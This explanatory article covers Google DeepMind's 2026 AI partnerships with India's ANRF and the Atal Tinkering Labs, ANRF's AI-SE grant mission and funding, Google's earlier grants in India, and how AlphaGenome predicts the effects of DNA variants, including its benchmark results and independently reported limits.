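# Google DeepMind's national AI partnerships in India

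## What was announced in New Delhi, and by whom

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, announced its national AI partnerships in India on 18 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It promised Indian researchers and schools access to its AI systems. Its two main partners are public bodies. The Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), which funds research for the Indian government, is to help bring three scientific AI tools to researchers. The Atal Innovation Mission runs the Atal Tinkering Labs, a network of school workshops for electronics, robotics and 3D printing. These workshops are to receive assistants that run on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models.

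The fullest statement of the terms comes from Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote it. In *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education*, Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli (2026) describe "a new partnership with Indian government bodies and local institutions". They place it within National Partnerships for AI, the company's programme of agreements to give governments access to its AI systems, and say that it builds on collaborations with the US and UK governments. They quote no Indian official.

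Google, DeepMind's parent company, made many other announcements that week. Its round-up, *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), includes the DeepMind partnerships as one item in a long list, alongside new fibre-optic routes between India and the United States, a climate technology centre with the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, and cloud services for a training platform that supports over 20 million public servants. Google also mentions a $15 billion investment in Indian AI infrastructure, which it had announced earlier. These are all separate from the promise to ANRF and the schools, though their funding is easily misattributed to the DeepMind partnerships.

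The summit was the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI that bring together governments, companies and civil society. Lokmat Times' *AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives its dates as 16 to 20 February, but India's IT ministry gives them as 18–19 February in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The summit's formal result was the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. It had 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations on 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and 91 by the time New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, covered it in March. Its closing paragraph, as reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, refers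 to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". Google's promises were separate from the declaration but came out in the same week.

### The organisations involved

Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google.org are behind the science partnership. Google Research is the company's other large research division, and Google.org is its philanthropic arm, which gives grants. Before the summit, Google had already pledged $8 million from Google.org in *Powering India's AI Progress* (2025), a post of 16 December. The money was for four AI centres that the Indian government had set up for health, cities, education and farming.

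ANRF is the Indian partner for science. By its own account, it has a mandate to lead "directed" research, aimed at particular national and social outcomes, and it works largely by inviting proposals and funding the best. The government also wants it to attract private money. At a review meeting, the science minister, Jitendra Singh, spoke of "private-sector co-investment" as part of its work, according to a government release republished by the Wadhwani Foundation as *Dr. Jitendra Singh Reviews ANRF; Emphasises culture of co-funding*. A partnership with a large technology company therefore fits the government's plans for ANRF.

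The Atal Innovation Mission is a programme of NITI Aayog, the government's policy body, and promotes innovation and entrepreneurship. The cabinet has given it 2,750 crore rupees (27.5 billion rupees) for the period to the end of March 2028, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves continuation of the Atal Innovation Mission*. Google is one of several companies that could claim a connection with its labs. At the same summit, the mission presented AI projects by 50 student teams under a scheme it runs with the chipmaker Intel, according to Construction World's *Atal Innovation Mission Highlights Student AI Innovations at Summit*.

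Hassabis and colleagues name only the labs as their partner, not the mission or NITI Aayog. Five months later, Ajjarapu and Dhar (2026) made the mission's part explicit in *Empowering India's next generation of innovators with ATL Saathi*. They wrote that Google had been working closely with the mission and included a statement by its director, Deepak Bagla.

### The promises to researchers

The stated purpose of the ANRF partnership is to "facilitate the adoption of AI models to advance science". Hassabis and colleagues say Google will provide access to its AI models for science and support hackathons (short events at which teams build software) and community contests. It will also enable training and mentorship for students, researchers and people early in their careers.

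The commitment on access is the most specific, because it comes with names:

- AlphaGenome, a model that is meant to help scientists understand how mutations in human DNA affect the working of genes.
- AI Co-scientist, a multi-agent system, which means that several AI model instances with different roles work on one task. Google presents it as a "virtual scientific collaborator".
- Earth AI, a collection of models for purposes that range from environmental monitoring to disaster response.

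The list begins with "including", so other tools could follow. Earth AI is a slightly odd inclusion, because Hassabis and colleagues describe its users as enterprises, nonprofits and cities and do not explain what a university scientist would do with it.

Their key sentence, that researchers and engineers in India "will be able to use" these tools, does not specify what kind of access they will have. Access could mean a web page with a sign-up form, an API (an interface through which a program can query a model that runs on its owner's servers), or open weights (model parameters that anyone can download and run, subject to a licence). It could be free or discounted, and use could be capped. Most importantly, Hassabis and colleagues do not say whether Indian researchers will get anything that researchers elsewhere lack. The partnership adds a great deal if it opens a tool that was previously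 closed to a geneticist in Pune, but little beyond publicity and perhaps some training if it offers the same registration that was already available to that geneticist.

The three cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, as a precedent. By the company's count, more than 180,000 researchers in India use it, making India its fourth-largest adopter. AlphaFold is an older tool that people had adopted before the partnership existed, but the figure does show that a large group of Indian scientists will use such a system when they can get it.

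The same part of the announcement includes a $30 million Google.org challenge for AI in science, but it is open to applicants worldwide, with no share set aside for India or ANRF.

### The promises to schools

For the Atal Tinkering Labs, Google promised to "help incorporate robotics and coding into local curricula", integrate Gemini into teachers' work, and build a "safely guardrailed" student assistant that follows national curriculum standards.

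Some of these are easier to check than others. Anyone could check whether an assistant for students exists, and a tester could compare its answers with the curriculum. Helping to put coding into "local curricula" is vaguer, since Hassabis and colleagues do not say which curricula they mean or who would have to approve a change. "Guardrailed" normally means that a developer has restricted what a system will answer or do. Hassabis and colleagues do not give an age range, say what the assistant will refuse, or describe a plan for testing it, and these details matter for software that children will use.

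The only worked example is about teachers. If a student's robot lacks a part or a circuit does not work, the teacher can point a camera at it or ask Gemini in a chat, and get advice on repairing it with materials at hand. The first product, a web application called ATL Saathi, was also for teachers, and its pilot began in July 2026 in an initial 100 schools.

In February, Hassabis and colleagues said that the labs serve more than 10,000 schools and 11 million students, which was the size of the whole network before Google became involved. They set no target for how many of those schools or students the assistants should reach.

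*Google DeepMind partners with ANRF to expand AI research, education access* (Ammad, 2026), published the day after the announcement, has a subheading that credits a "Google-ANRF initiative" with support for 11 million students across schools and counts the worldwide $30 million challenge as part of that initiative. The mistake is understandable, because Google announced everything in one text and referred to "a new partnership" in the singular. But the announcement gives ANRF no role in the school workshops and gives the Atal Innovation Mission no role in the access to AlphaGenome. Each arrangement has its own public partner, so progress in one is not evidence of progress in the other.

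### Textbooks and a language research hub

Two further items in the education part of the announcement were already public in December 2025, so the summit mainly gave them more publicity.

The first is a deal with PM Publishers, a private schoolbook publisher. Hassabis and colleagues say Gemini will turn two million printed textbooks, across more than 250 titles and 2,000 schools, into "AI-powered interactive journeys". Each book carries a QR code that students scan to open a Gem, a customised version of Gemini that summarises the book and answers questions about it.

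PM Publishers had announced this on 9 December in a press release, available as ThePrint's *PM Publishers Partners with Google to Transform 2 Million Textbooks*. The books run from nursery to Class 10 and cover computer science, English, Hindi, art and craft, general knowledge and "Foundation" subjects. For the youngest children, the Gem is really a tool for parents. The headline refers to two million textbooks, but in the text the publisher expects to reach over two million *students*. The two figures agree only if each pupil has about one PM book, which seems unlikely for a publisher with so many subjects. The publisher also says it has "fine-tuned" the Gems on each textbook, which ordinarily means training the model further. Google calls them "specialized versions" of Gemini, which could equally describe an ordinary model with the book attached as a file.

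The scheme was due to start in the 2026–27 school year, but as of December 2026 neither company appears to have reported how many books went out with codes, how many students scanned them, or whether the answers were any good. Google has since worked with another Indian publisher, S Chand. In October, *Gemini Notebook makes hundreds of textbooks available to help students learn* (Venkatraman, 2026) announced that users could add textbooks from S Chand and the American publisher OpenStax to a different Google product. This is evidence of Google's continued interest in textbooks, but it doesn't show how the PM Publishers scheme has gone.

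The other item is the Indic Language Technologies Research Hub at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, which aims to ensure that AI serves India's many languages. Google.org made a founding contribution of $2 million, a sum Google had announced in its December post. The hub commemorates Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a pioneer of computing in Indian languages who trained generations of researchers and was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. In February, Hassabis and colleagues added only that they would "help incorporate India's linguistic diversity into AI", and announced no new money or project.

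There seems to be no later account of the hub's staff or research. In November 2026 Google committed $5 million to AI research on Indian languages, agriculture and education at IIT Kharagpur, a different institute on the other side of the country (IANS, *Google's $5 million support for IIT Kharagpur*, 2026).

Hassabis and colleagues also describe work in farming and electricity, which they acknowledge is older. This work includes the announcement's only forecasting result. When Google tested its WeatherNext weather models in the wind-power forecasts of Open Climate Fix, a partner organisation, accuracy improved by up to 8 per cent. The result does not apply to the three tools for ANRF's researchers or the assistants for schools.

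### Terms that remain unpublished

Hassabis and colleagues omit several terms one would expect in an agreement between a company and a state. They give no budget or duration for the ANRF partnership, no number of researchers who will receive access, and no rule for who qualifies. The sums they mention, $30 million and $2 million, belong to the worldwide challenge and to the hub in Bombay. Without a duration, it is impossible to say when Google would have kept its promise or when it would be free to withdraw the tools.

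The parties have not published an agreement either. It could be a contract, a memorandum of understanding or something less formal, and each would bind Google to a different degree. Without the text, outsiders also cannot know what the parties agreed about data. A scientist who uses AI Co-scientist may well type in an unpublished idea, and a child who uses a school assistant will reveal personal information. The parties may have settled how to handle such data in private.

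No Indian ministry or agency seems to have issued a counterpart to the February text, which might have filled some of these gaps. The nearest thing is ANRF's page for its own grant programme, AI for Science and Engineering (the AI-SE mission), which lists Google and the Gates Foundation as non-government partners and places Google in the part of the programme on biology and the life sciences. The page confirms that ANRF and Google work together. But ANRF's research areas, funding terms and eligibility rules do not mention AlphaGenome, AI Co-scientist or Earth AI, and ANRF does not say whether Google's role in the grants is connected to the promise made at the summit. As for the schools, Bagla warmly welcomed ATL Saathi in a statement on Google DeepMind's website but made no specific commitment on behalf of the Atal Innovation Mission.

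## AI for science in India before the summit

ANRF was just over two years old when it became Google's partner. In *ANRF Vision*, the foundation's chief executive, Shivkumar Kalyanaraman, traces the idea for ANRF to the National Education Policy of 2020, which proposed a national foundation to improve research in Indian universities and colleges. Parliament passed the ANRF Act in 2023. When the act took effect on 5 February 2024, the government dissolved an older funder, the Science and Engineering Research Board, and ANRF relaunched some of the board's grants under new names.

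The prime minister presides over ANRF's governing board, which sets its direction, and the government's Principal Scientific Adviser chairs the executive council that runs its programmes. The board first met in September 2024. Part of ANRF's job is to spread research beyond a few elite institutes, since, according to one of Kalyanaraman's slides, about 95 per cent of students attend state universities and colleges. One of its early programmes pairs 7 established institutions with 45 that have less research experience.

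### A research funder that relies on donors

The government planned for ANRF to receive 50,000 crore rupees (500 billion rupees) between 2023 and 2028. It would provide 14,000 crore itself, The Statesman reported, citing a parliamentary answer by the science minister, Jitendra Singh. The remaining 36,000 crore, or 72 per cent, was to come from donations.

Singh's list of possible donors includes philanthropies, international bodies and state-owned companies as well as private ones, although the headline of BioVoice's *Private sector to contribute Rs 36,000 Cr* attributes the whole sum to private companies. Some of the "private" money could therefore be public. The government also hoped to tap corporate social responsibility funds, according to OrissaPOST (2023). These funds are the share of profits that Indian law requires large companies to spend on social causes.

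Neither ANRF nor the ministry seems to have published how much donors have paid so far. Kalyanaraman lists the Gates Foundation for 250 crore rupees in ANRF's medical technology mission, with equal shares from ANRF and the Department of Health Research. The foundation's share is less than 1 per cent of the 36,000 crore. ANRF has also exchanged a letter of intent, which is not a payment, on co-funding with another philanthropy. Wadhwani Foundation's *Unique Tie-up Between Apex Govt Research Body and Private Foundation* describes the arrangement as the first of its kind. Any total would be hard to compile because ANRF lets partners pay researchers directly.

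The government's share also started slowly. Its revised allocation to ANRF for 2024–25 was 9.66 billion rupees (966 crore), according to Construction World's *India Sets Up Anusandhan Foundation to Boost National Research*. Spread evenly over five years, the 14,000 crore would have come to 2,800 crore a year. Google promised tools and training in February but did not state a sum, so the promise did not visibly fill the gap.

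ANRF also holds the Research, Development and Innovation Fund, which is separate from its research budget and much larger. The fund has 100,000 crore rupees (1 trillion rupees) to encourage research by private industry. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *RDI FUND* (2025) explains that it offers cheap long-term loans and equity for technologies that are ready for prototypes and pilot projects, while ANRF's grants pay for earlier research. University scientists who want to use AI in their work would normally apply for the grants.

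### The AI-SE mission

The AI-SE mission is the part of ANRF's work closest to what Google promised. ANRF (2025) set out the mission's terms in a first call for proposals dated 30 September 2025, almost five months before the summit. ANRF wanted AI that models science and engineering directly. For example, a team might train a model to replace one slow step of a climate simulation or to propose enzymes for a chemical process.

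The mission has four programmes. ANRF and the IT ministry take part in all of them, and each also has other partners. The table shows the programmes as of November 2026.

| Programme | Some of its topics | Other partners |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Science and Science of AI | Batteries, chemistry, astrophysics, mathematics | Gates Foundation |
| AI for Engineering | New materials, chip design, naval systems, robotics | Defence Research and Development Organisation |
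| AI for Earth, Atmosphere and Ocean Sciences | Short-term rain forecasts, climate models, mineral exploration | Ministries for earth sciences and renewable energy |
| AI for Bio and Life Sciences | Enzyme design, drug discovery, gene therapy, vaccines | Department of Biotechnology, Google, Gates Foundation |

A project can receive up to 30 crore rupees (300 million rupees) over three years, or up to 50 crore in rare cases. ANRF allows researchers to spend up to 70 per cent of a project's cost (21 crore of a 30 crore grant) on access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Researchers cannot buy the chips and must get all GPU time through a shared service that the IT ministry runs, so a large part of each grant may go back to the government.

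In return, every project must release an open-source model, an open dataset or both as its main product. Teams must also publish their code and the scripts needed to reproduce the results. This requirement could complicate work that builds on Google's tools if Google's licences restrict what scientists may release.

ANRF wrote its own licence for these releases by adapting the MIT licence, a short and very permissive licence common in software, and adding limits on use. One limit rules out "any military or defence purposes", which is strange for a mission that has a defence research agency as a partner and invites proposals on materials for defence and on digital copies of naval propulsion systems. ANRF also calls its licence compatible with the MIT licence, which has no such limits, so a foreign laboratory that wants to reuse an Indian model may need legal advice on whether the limits apply.

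### From the first call to the current one

The first call drew 1,864 proposals, according to the Department of Science & Technology's *Annual Report 2025-26*. Applicants had to submit a short pre-proposal first, and ANRF invites full proposals only from those who pass this stage.

In the current call, ANRF has kept the grant limits and GPU rules but tightened the conditions for teams. It previously encouraged applicants to work with companies, but now requires each team to include two institutions eligible for funding and at least one outside partner, which can be a company, hospital, nonprofit or international body. ANRF rejects any team without an AI researcher. It has also added 12 challenges, including maternal and newborn health, robotics, crop breeding and laboratories in which AI directs the experiments.

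It is still unclear how many projects ANRF has funded. It must have approved some, because it bars the lead researcher of any project approved in the previous call from applying again. But in June 2026, the project list on the website of Venture Center, which supports the mission's grantees, still read "Coming Soon". Singh named the mission in a parliamentary reply about biotechnology in July, but Indian Pharma Post's report of that reply, *Govt expands AI-driven biotech research* (2026), gives no count.

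At a conference in October, Kalyanaraman gave a figure of "more than 100" projects, but this probably isn't the missing number. EconoTimes' *India’s ANRF Chief Highlights Deep Science at the World Summit* (2026) notes that the original news report gave no date for the figure and didn't specify which programmes it covered. The figure also can't be the total for all of ANRF's grants, because ANRF had already selected 718 projects in its early-career researcher scheme alone.

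ANRF chose 7 of the 227 proposals for its electric vehicle mission, about 3 per cent. At the same rate, AI-SE's first call would produce between 50 and 60 projects, but this is only a rough guess, and the two missions' grants may differ a lot in size.

The mission also has a contests track meant to draw in students and researchers from less prominent institutions. In the first call, ANRF aimed for around ten national competitions over the year, with prizes and GPU time for winners. One was a hackathon on climate and environmental problems that ran from 1 March to 5 April 2026, just after the summit. Google had promised in February to support hackathons, but ANRF's *AISEHack* (2026) lists IBM and IIT Delhi as the co-organisers.

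### When Google joined, and what it contributes

In September 2025, ANRF named only government bodies as the mission's partners and wrote that it would add others, including non-governmental organisations. In undated slides, Kalyanaraman adds the Gates Foundation but not Google. ANRF had added Google to the mission's web page by November 2026, so Google joined within those 14 months, probably after the Gates Foundation. ANRF gives no date, so Google may have joined before or after the February promise.

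Google's contribution is just as unclear. ANRF says it will provide most of the money for the projects itself, the IT ministry will supply GPUs, and four other ministries and agencies will support or co-fund projects in their own fields. Its account of the funding does not mention Google, but this does not prove that Google pays nothing, since it also leaves out the Gates Foundation, a major funder of another ANRF mission. Google might be giving money, engineers' time or access to its models.

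The mission's rules allow a foreign company to take part in individual projects. Google could join a team as its outside partner, and one of its engineers could serve as an "Honorary PI", a title for technical collaborators who are not eligible to lead a project. Google would receive no money from ANRF, and the team would have to release its results under ANRF's licence even if Google had paid for part of the work.

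The life sciences are a sensible place for Google in the mission if it is contributing AlphaGenome, because Indian geneticists have a lot of new data to interpret. GenomeIndia, a separate government project, has sequenced 10,174 whole genomes and found nearly 180 million variants, or differences from the reference DNA sequence. About 7 million were previously unknown, according to Indian Pharma Post. Earth AI would fit better in the programme on earth, atmosphere and ocean sciences, but ANRF does not list Google as a partner there.

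### AlphaFold's Indian users

Before the partnership, Indian scientists were already using AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein can do in a cell. Finding this shape by experiment may take months or years for a single protein.

AlphaFold starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and compares it with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably sit close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network, which Google DeepMind trained on structures found by experiment, turns clues like this into a three-dimensional model and estimates how reliable each part is. The latest version also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and ligands (molecules that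 bind to a protein, including many drugs).

Hassabis and colleagues report that AlphaFold has more than 180,000 users in India but do not explain whom they count. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute offer more than 200 million predicted protein structures in a free online database, so a user could be a biologist who runs predictions every week or a student who once looked up a protein. The total could include everyone since the database opened or only recent users.

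India's fourth place among AlphaFold adopters is roughly what one would expect from the size of its research system. A ranking by number of users favours countries with many scientists, and India ranks third in the world by number of research publications, according to US figures that the Department of Science & Technology cites.

The count and the ranking do not measure what these researchers achieved with AlphaFold. To judge that, one would need to know which structures they later confirmed in the laboratory, or which experiments a prediction let them skip.

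### Google's grants of December 2025

Two months before the summit, Google announced a set of grants for AI in India. The largest was $8 million for the government's four AI centres. TANUH, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, works on treating non-communicable diseases, and the Airawat Research Foundation at IIT Kanpur studies how AI could change the way cities are run. A centre at IIT Madras works on education, and ANNAM.AI at IIT Ropar works on farming. Google did not say how the four would divide the money.

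The health grants were mostly for applications. Google gave $2.5 million to Wadhwani AI, an Indian nonprofit, to help pilot HealthVaani, an assistant for community health workers and staff at village childcare centres. It runs on Gemini, which translates and writes the answers. Google cited an outside estimate that AI tools could allow health workers to make 98 million more visits to rural patients each year. The estimate is for AI tools in general, and Google reported no results from HealthVaani itself.

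A further $400,000 was for new health models based on MedGemma, Google's open medical model. The company Ajna Lens was to work with experts from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences on the first of these, which would cover skin conditions and outpatient triage. Google was also working with the National Health Authority to convert millions of unstructured medical records, such as doctors' notes, into a standard format that computers can read, but it gave no funding figure for this work.

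Google's funding for work on language included $2 million for the hub at IIT Bombay and $2 million for Wadhwani AI to develop Garuda, an Indian language model for agriculture. Garuda is intended to power a smartphone app that advises farmers on crops, livestock and pests. Two start-ups that use Gemma, Google's family of open models, to build voice and e-governance services received $50,000 each. IIT Bombay received the same amount for a database of diseases and genetic conditions relevant to the Indian population.

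Together these grants come to about $15 million. A single AI-SE project can receive the equivalent of $3 million to $4 million, so the grants would pay for four or five projects at the mission's usual upper limit. None of the money went to ANRF, and Google did not mention the agency. Google was already a significant supporter of Indian research without ANRF's help. By its own count, it had funded nearly 1,000 years of PhD-level work at more than 25 Indian institutions over the previous five years.

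In December Google also uploaded all 22 of its Gemma models to AIKosh, the Indian government's platform for open data and models. AIKosh is one of the places where AI-SE teams must deposit their own work. A team can download a Gemma model, train it further on specialised data, as ANRF encourages, and run it on the IT ministry's GPUs without asking Google for access.

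## How AlphaGenome predicts the effects of DNA mutations

About 2 per cent of the human genome codes for proteins. A mutation in this part can change a protein directly, as the sickle cell anaemia mutation does, and geneticists have reasonable ways to judge such changes. Mutations in the rest of the genome are much harder to interpret, and they make up more than 98 per cent of the variants observed in people. AlphaGenome, the first tool on Google's list for Indian researchers, predicts what a variant in non-coding DNA does inside a cell.

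Much non-coding DNA matters because it controls genes. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, starting near a stretch of DNA called a promoter. Other stretches, called enhancers, can speed up the copying from hundreds of thousands of letters away. Promoters and enhancers work through transcription factors, proteins that attach to short DNA sequences called motifs, mostly where the DNA is loosely packed. The cell then splices the RNA, cutting out some pieces and joining the rest. A single changed letter can disturb any of these steps, sometimes in one tissue and not in others.

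### A model trained on laboratory measurements

AlphaGenome is a sequence-to-function model, which means that its developers trained it to predict laboratory measurements from DNA. Some Indian press reports mistakenly called it a language model. A genomic language model trains on DNA sequence alone, typically by predicting missing letters, much as a chatbot's model trains on text. Li, Luo and Huang (2026) tested both kinds of model in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models* and note that they share parts of their architecture, so the mix-up is understandable.

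The measurements come as tracks. A track gives a number for each position along the genome, for one kind of experiment in one kind of cell. One track might show how much RNA liver cells make from each position. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts 5,930 tracks for humans and 1,128 for mice. The tracks fall into 11 output types. The preprint appeared in June 2025, and *Nature* published the final paper on 28 January 2026, three weeks before Google's announcement in New Delhi.

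| What the model predicts | Output types | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gene activity | Amount of RNA (RNA-seq), and two measures of where copying starts (CAGE and PRO-cap) | 1 letter |
| Splicing | Splice sites, how often cells use each site, and which sites they join | 1 letter |
| How open the DNA is | Two measures of accessibility (DNase-seq and ATAC-seq) | 1 letter |
| Proteins on the DNA | Transcription factor binding, and chemical marks on the histones that package DNA | 128 letters |
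| Folding of the DNA | Maps of which parts touch each other | 2,048 letters |

AlphaGenome takes in a stretch of about one million DNA letters, with a label for human or mouse. Convolutional layers first pick up short local patterns, such as motifs, and condense the sequence into a coarser summary. Transformer layers then relate distant parts of the summary to each other, so that an enhancer can affect the prediction for a gene far away. A decoder expands the result back to single letters, and a separate output layer for each type of experiment turns it into tracks. A million letters is enough to include most of a gene's controls. Of 471 pairs of enhancers and genes that experiments had confirmed, 465 fit within that distance.

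Earlier models could either handle long DNA sequences or make detailed predictions, but not both. SpliceAI predicts splicing letter by letter but reads no more than about 10,000 letters at a time. Borzoi, AlphaGenome's closest rival, covers roughly 500,000 letters but predicts in blocks of 32, which blurs fine features such as splice sites. To give AlphaGenome both range and detail, Google DeepMind split each training sequence across eight of Google's AI chips, which exchanged information as they ran.

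Training had two stages. In the first, the team trained copies of the model to reproduce tracks from experiments on the human and mouse reference genomes. Some copies trained on three quarters of the genome, leaving the rest for testing, and others trained on all of it. In the second stage, called distillation, a new model learned to reproduce the predictions of the copies trained on the whole genome, including those for sequences with random mutations.

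Laboratories have not measured tracks for these randomly mutated sequences, so the model could learn only from the teachers' predictions. When Avsec and colleagues left the mutations out, the model's score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene activity fell by 0.06, about the size of AlphaGenome's lead over Borzoi on that task. The finished model can score a variant in under a second on one high-end GPU.

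### Scoring a variant

To score a variant, a researcher runs the model on the reference sequence and on the same sequence with the variant, then compares the predicted tracks. The comparison depends on the output type. For openness, the researcher looks at a small window around the variant. For splicing, the score is the largest difference at any splice site or junction. For gene activity, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two predicted RNA amounts, so zero means no change.

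The researcher also has to choose a type of cell. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* examines the gene that makes blood Rh-positive, using the tracks for a cell line in which that gene is active. The same variants might seem to have no effect in a cell where the gene is inactive.

One variant in the gene *APOL4* changes an A to a C, and people with the C make less *APOL4* RNA in the colon. AlphaGenome gives the variant a score of −1.52 on a natural logarithmic scale, which means a predicted fall in the gene's activity to about 22 per cent of its original level. To find out why, Avsec and colleagues changed each nearby letter in turn and ran the model again, a method called in silico mutagenesis. The results suggested that the C breaks a splicing signal, so the cell makes a faulty RNA.

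A raw score of −1.52 is hard to judge on its own, so the first version of AlphaGenome also gives a quantile score, which compares the variant with common variants. The *APOL4* variant's quantile score was −1.00, at the extreme end of the scale.

### The TAL1 mutations in leukaemia

The most detailed published example concerns T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer. In some patients, non-coding mutations make a gene called *TAL1* too active. Biologists had already found such mutations upstream of the gene, inside one of its introns (pieces that the cell cuts out during splicing), and beyond its far end. One upstream mutation, about 7,500 letters from where *TAL1* starts, replaces a C with ACG.

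AlphaGenome has no tracks for the cell type in which this leukaemia begins, so Avsec and colleagues used the closest match, an early blood-forming cell from bone marrow. With the mutation in place, the model predicted more of two histone marks that accompany active enhancers at the mutation site. It also predicted fewer repressive marks near the start of *TAL1*, more of a mark that accompanies transcription along the gene, and more *TAL1* RNA. Together, these predictions match the experimental finding that the mutation creates an enhancer that switches the gene on.

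In silico mutagenesis indicated why the model predicted a rise in activity. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 letters of the site had any predicted effect on *TAL1*. The extra letters create a motif for the transcription factor MYB, and the predicted rise depended on that motif. Researchers had discovered the same mechanism in the laboratory in 2014. The model also identified a second motif nearby whose role is still unknown, which gives laboratories something new to test.

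Avsec and colleagues compared the cancer mutations with random sequences of the same length to check that AlphaGenome wasn't simply predicting a rise for any insertion. The cancer mutations had larger predicted effects on *TAL1*. But the team already knew the answer, so they knew which gene and cell type to look at. A geneticist with a new patient's genome would have thousands of variants to consider and often wouldn't know which gene matters.

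Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), released in September, is a database of predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. It condenses the predictions for each variant into one AVI score, which also draws on AlphaMissense, the company's model for protein changes. According to Fortune (2026), a score of 10 puts a variant among the 10 per cent with the most impact, and a score of 30 among the top 0.1 per cent.

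Scientists at the Broad Institute, a research centre in the United States, used the score to search through variants from unsolved cases of rare disease. They found one that affects *DNM1*, a gene linked to severe epilepsy. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which would make the protein too long, and experiments supported the prediction. This is better evidence than the *TAL1* result, because the researchers didn't start from a known answer. But it is one success, and Google DeepMind does not say how many high-scoring variants turned out to be harmless.

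Gareth Hawkes, a researcher at the University of Exeter, used the Atlas to group rare variants in the genomes of over 54,000 people in the UK Biobank, and found 22 per cent more links between non-coding variants and protein levels. The database is 30 times larger than AlphaFold's but "far less accurate", according to Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*. Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, calls it a starting point.

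### Results against earlier models

Avsec and colleagues tested how well AlphaGenome predicts tracks for DNA it had not trained on, and it beat the best outside model in 22 of 24 tests. It also matched or beat the best outside model in 25 of 26 tests on the effects of variants. Its lead varies a lot between tests. In the table, a perfect score is always 1.

| Test | AlphaGenome | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
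| Does a variant raise or lower gene activity? (0.5 is guessing) | 0.80 | 0.75 (Borzoi) |
| How large is the effect on gene activity? (rank correlation) | 0.49 | 0.39 (Borzoi) |
| Which variants near splice sites cause disease? | 0.57 | 0.55 (Pangolin) |
| Which variants change where an RNA ends? | 0.629 | 0.621 (Borzoi) |
| Which rare variants disrupted splicing in a laboratory assay? | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

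The bottom row appears to be the only one of the 26 tests in which another model outperformed AlphaGenome. That model, Pangolin, specializes in splicing. AlphaGenome beat it in other splicing tests, though usually by about 0.02.

For the top row, Avsec and colleagues report a 25.5 per cent improvement, as the score rises from 0.75 to 0.80. They measure improvement relative to random guessing, which scores 0.5, so the rise is from 0.25 to 0.30 above chance. These rounded figures give 20 per cent, and rounding probably accounts for some of the difference. The gain is clearer when a researcher keeps only the predictions confident enough to get the direction right 90 per cent of the time. AlphaGenome then covers 41 per cent of the known variants that affect gene activity, compared with 19 per cent for Borzoi.

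The developers chose and ran all these tests themselves. David Kelley, who worked with them on an earlier model but not on this one, called AlphaGenome "incremental but real progress" in Scientific American. His assessment is consistent with the test results, though he isn't fully independent because he works at Calico, which belongs to Google's parent company.

### Independent tests and known limits

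Avsec and colleagues did not test whether AlphaGenome can predict differences between individuals, which they call a known weakness of such models. Shen (2025) tested this in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, using data from 953 people. Shen ran the model on people's own DNA around 300 genes and checked whether those with higher predicted gene activity had higher measured activity. The correlation was positive in 2,459 of 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue and negative in the other 971. For Enformer, an earlier DeepMind model, the correlation was negative more often than positive. Much simpler statistical models that Shen trained on data from individuals did better than both, although they need RNA data from many people for each gene.

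Li and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 with a different group of people. AlphaGenome was the best of the models that had not been trained on individuals, but its correlations were modest. They were statistically significant for 64 of 200 genes, at a lenient threshold that about 20 would have passed by chance.

Another weakness is that AlphaGenome's errors vary with a variant's distance from the gene. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint from July, compared the model's scores for gene activity with laboratory measurements of 20,549 variants in 15 promoters and enhancers. At promoters, the predicted effects were typically spread 2.3 times as widely as the measured ones. At enhancers 10,000 or more letters from their gene, the predicted spread was about a tenth of the measured one, so a score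 that is ordinary at a promoter could be extreme at a distant enhancer. Ranking all the variants together by score was barely better than chance at finding those with real effects (0.56, where 0.5 is guessing).

Rankings within a single promoter or enhancer were more useful, with correlations of up to 0.52, though no distant enhancer had a correlation above 0.26. Even at a promoter, AlphaGenome may not rank the most important variant first. The most common non-coding driver mutation in human cancer, in the promoter of the gene *TERT*, had the largest measured effect of 777 variants, but AlphaGenome ranked it 14th.

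Part of the mismatch over distance may come from the laboratory method. In these assays, researchers take a stretch of DNA out of its natural place and use it to drive a reporter gene, so the distance to its usual gene does not affect the result. AlphaGenome predicts the effect on the usual gene, which in one case was 335,000 letters away, so some weakening of the effect is expected. But Avsec and colleagues found a bias in the same direction in experiments that suppressed enhancers in their natural place, where AlphaGenome underestimated the effects of the most distant ones. The bias therefore seems real, though it may be smaller than reported in the preprint.

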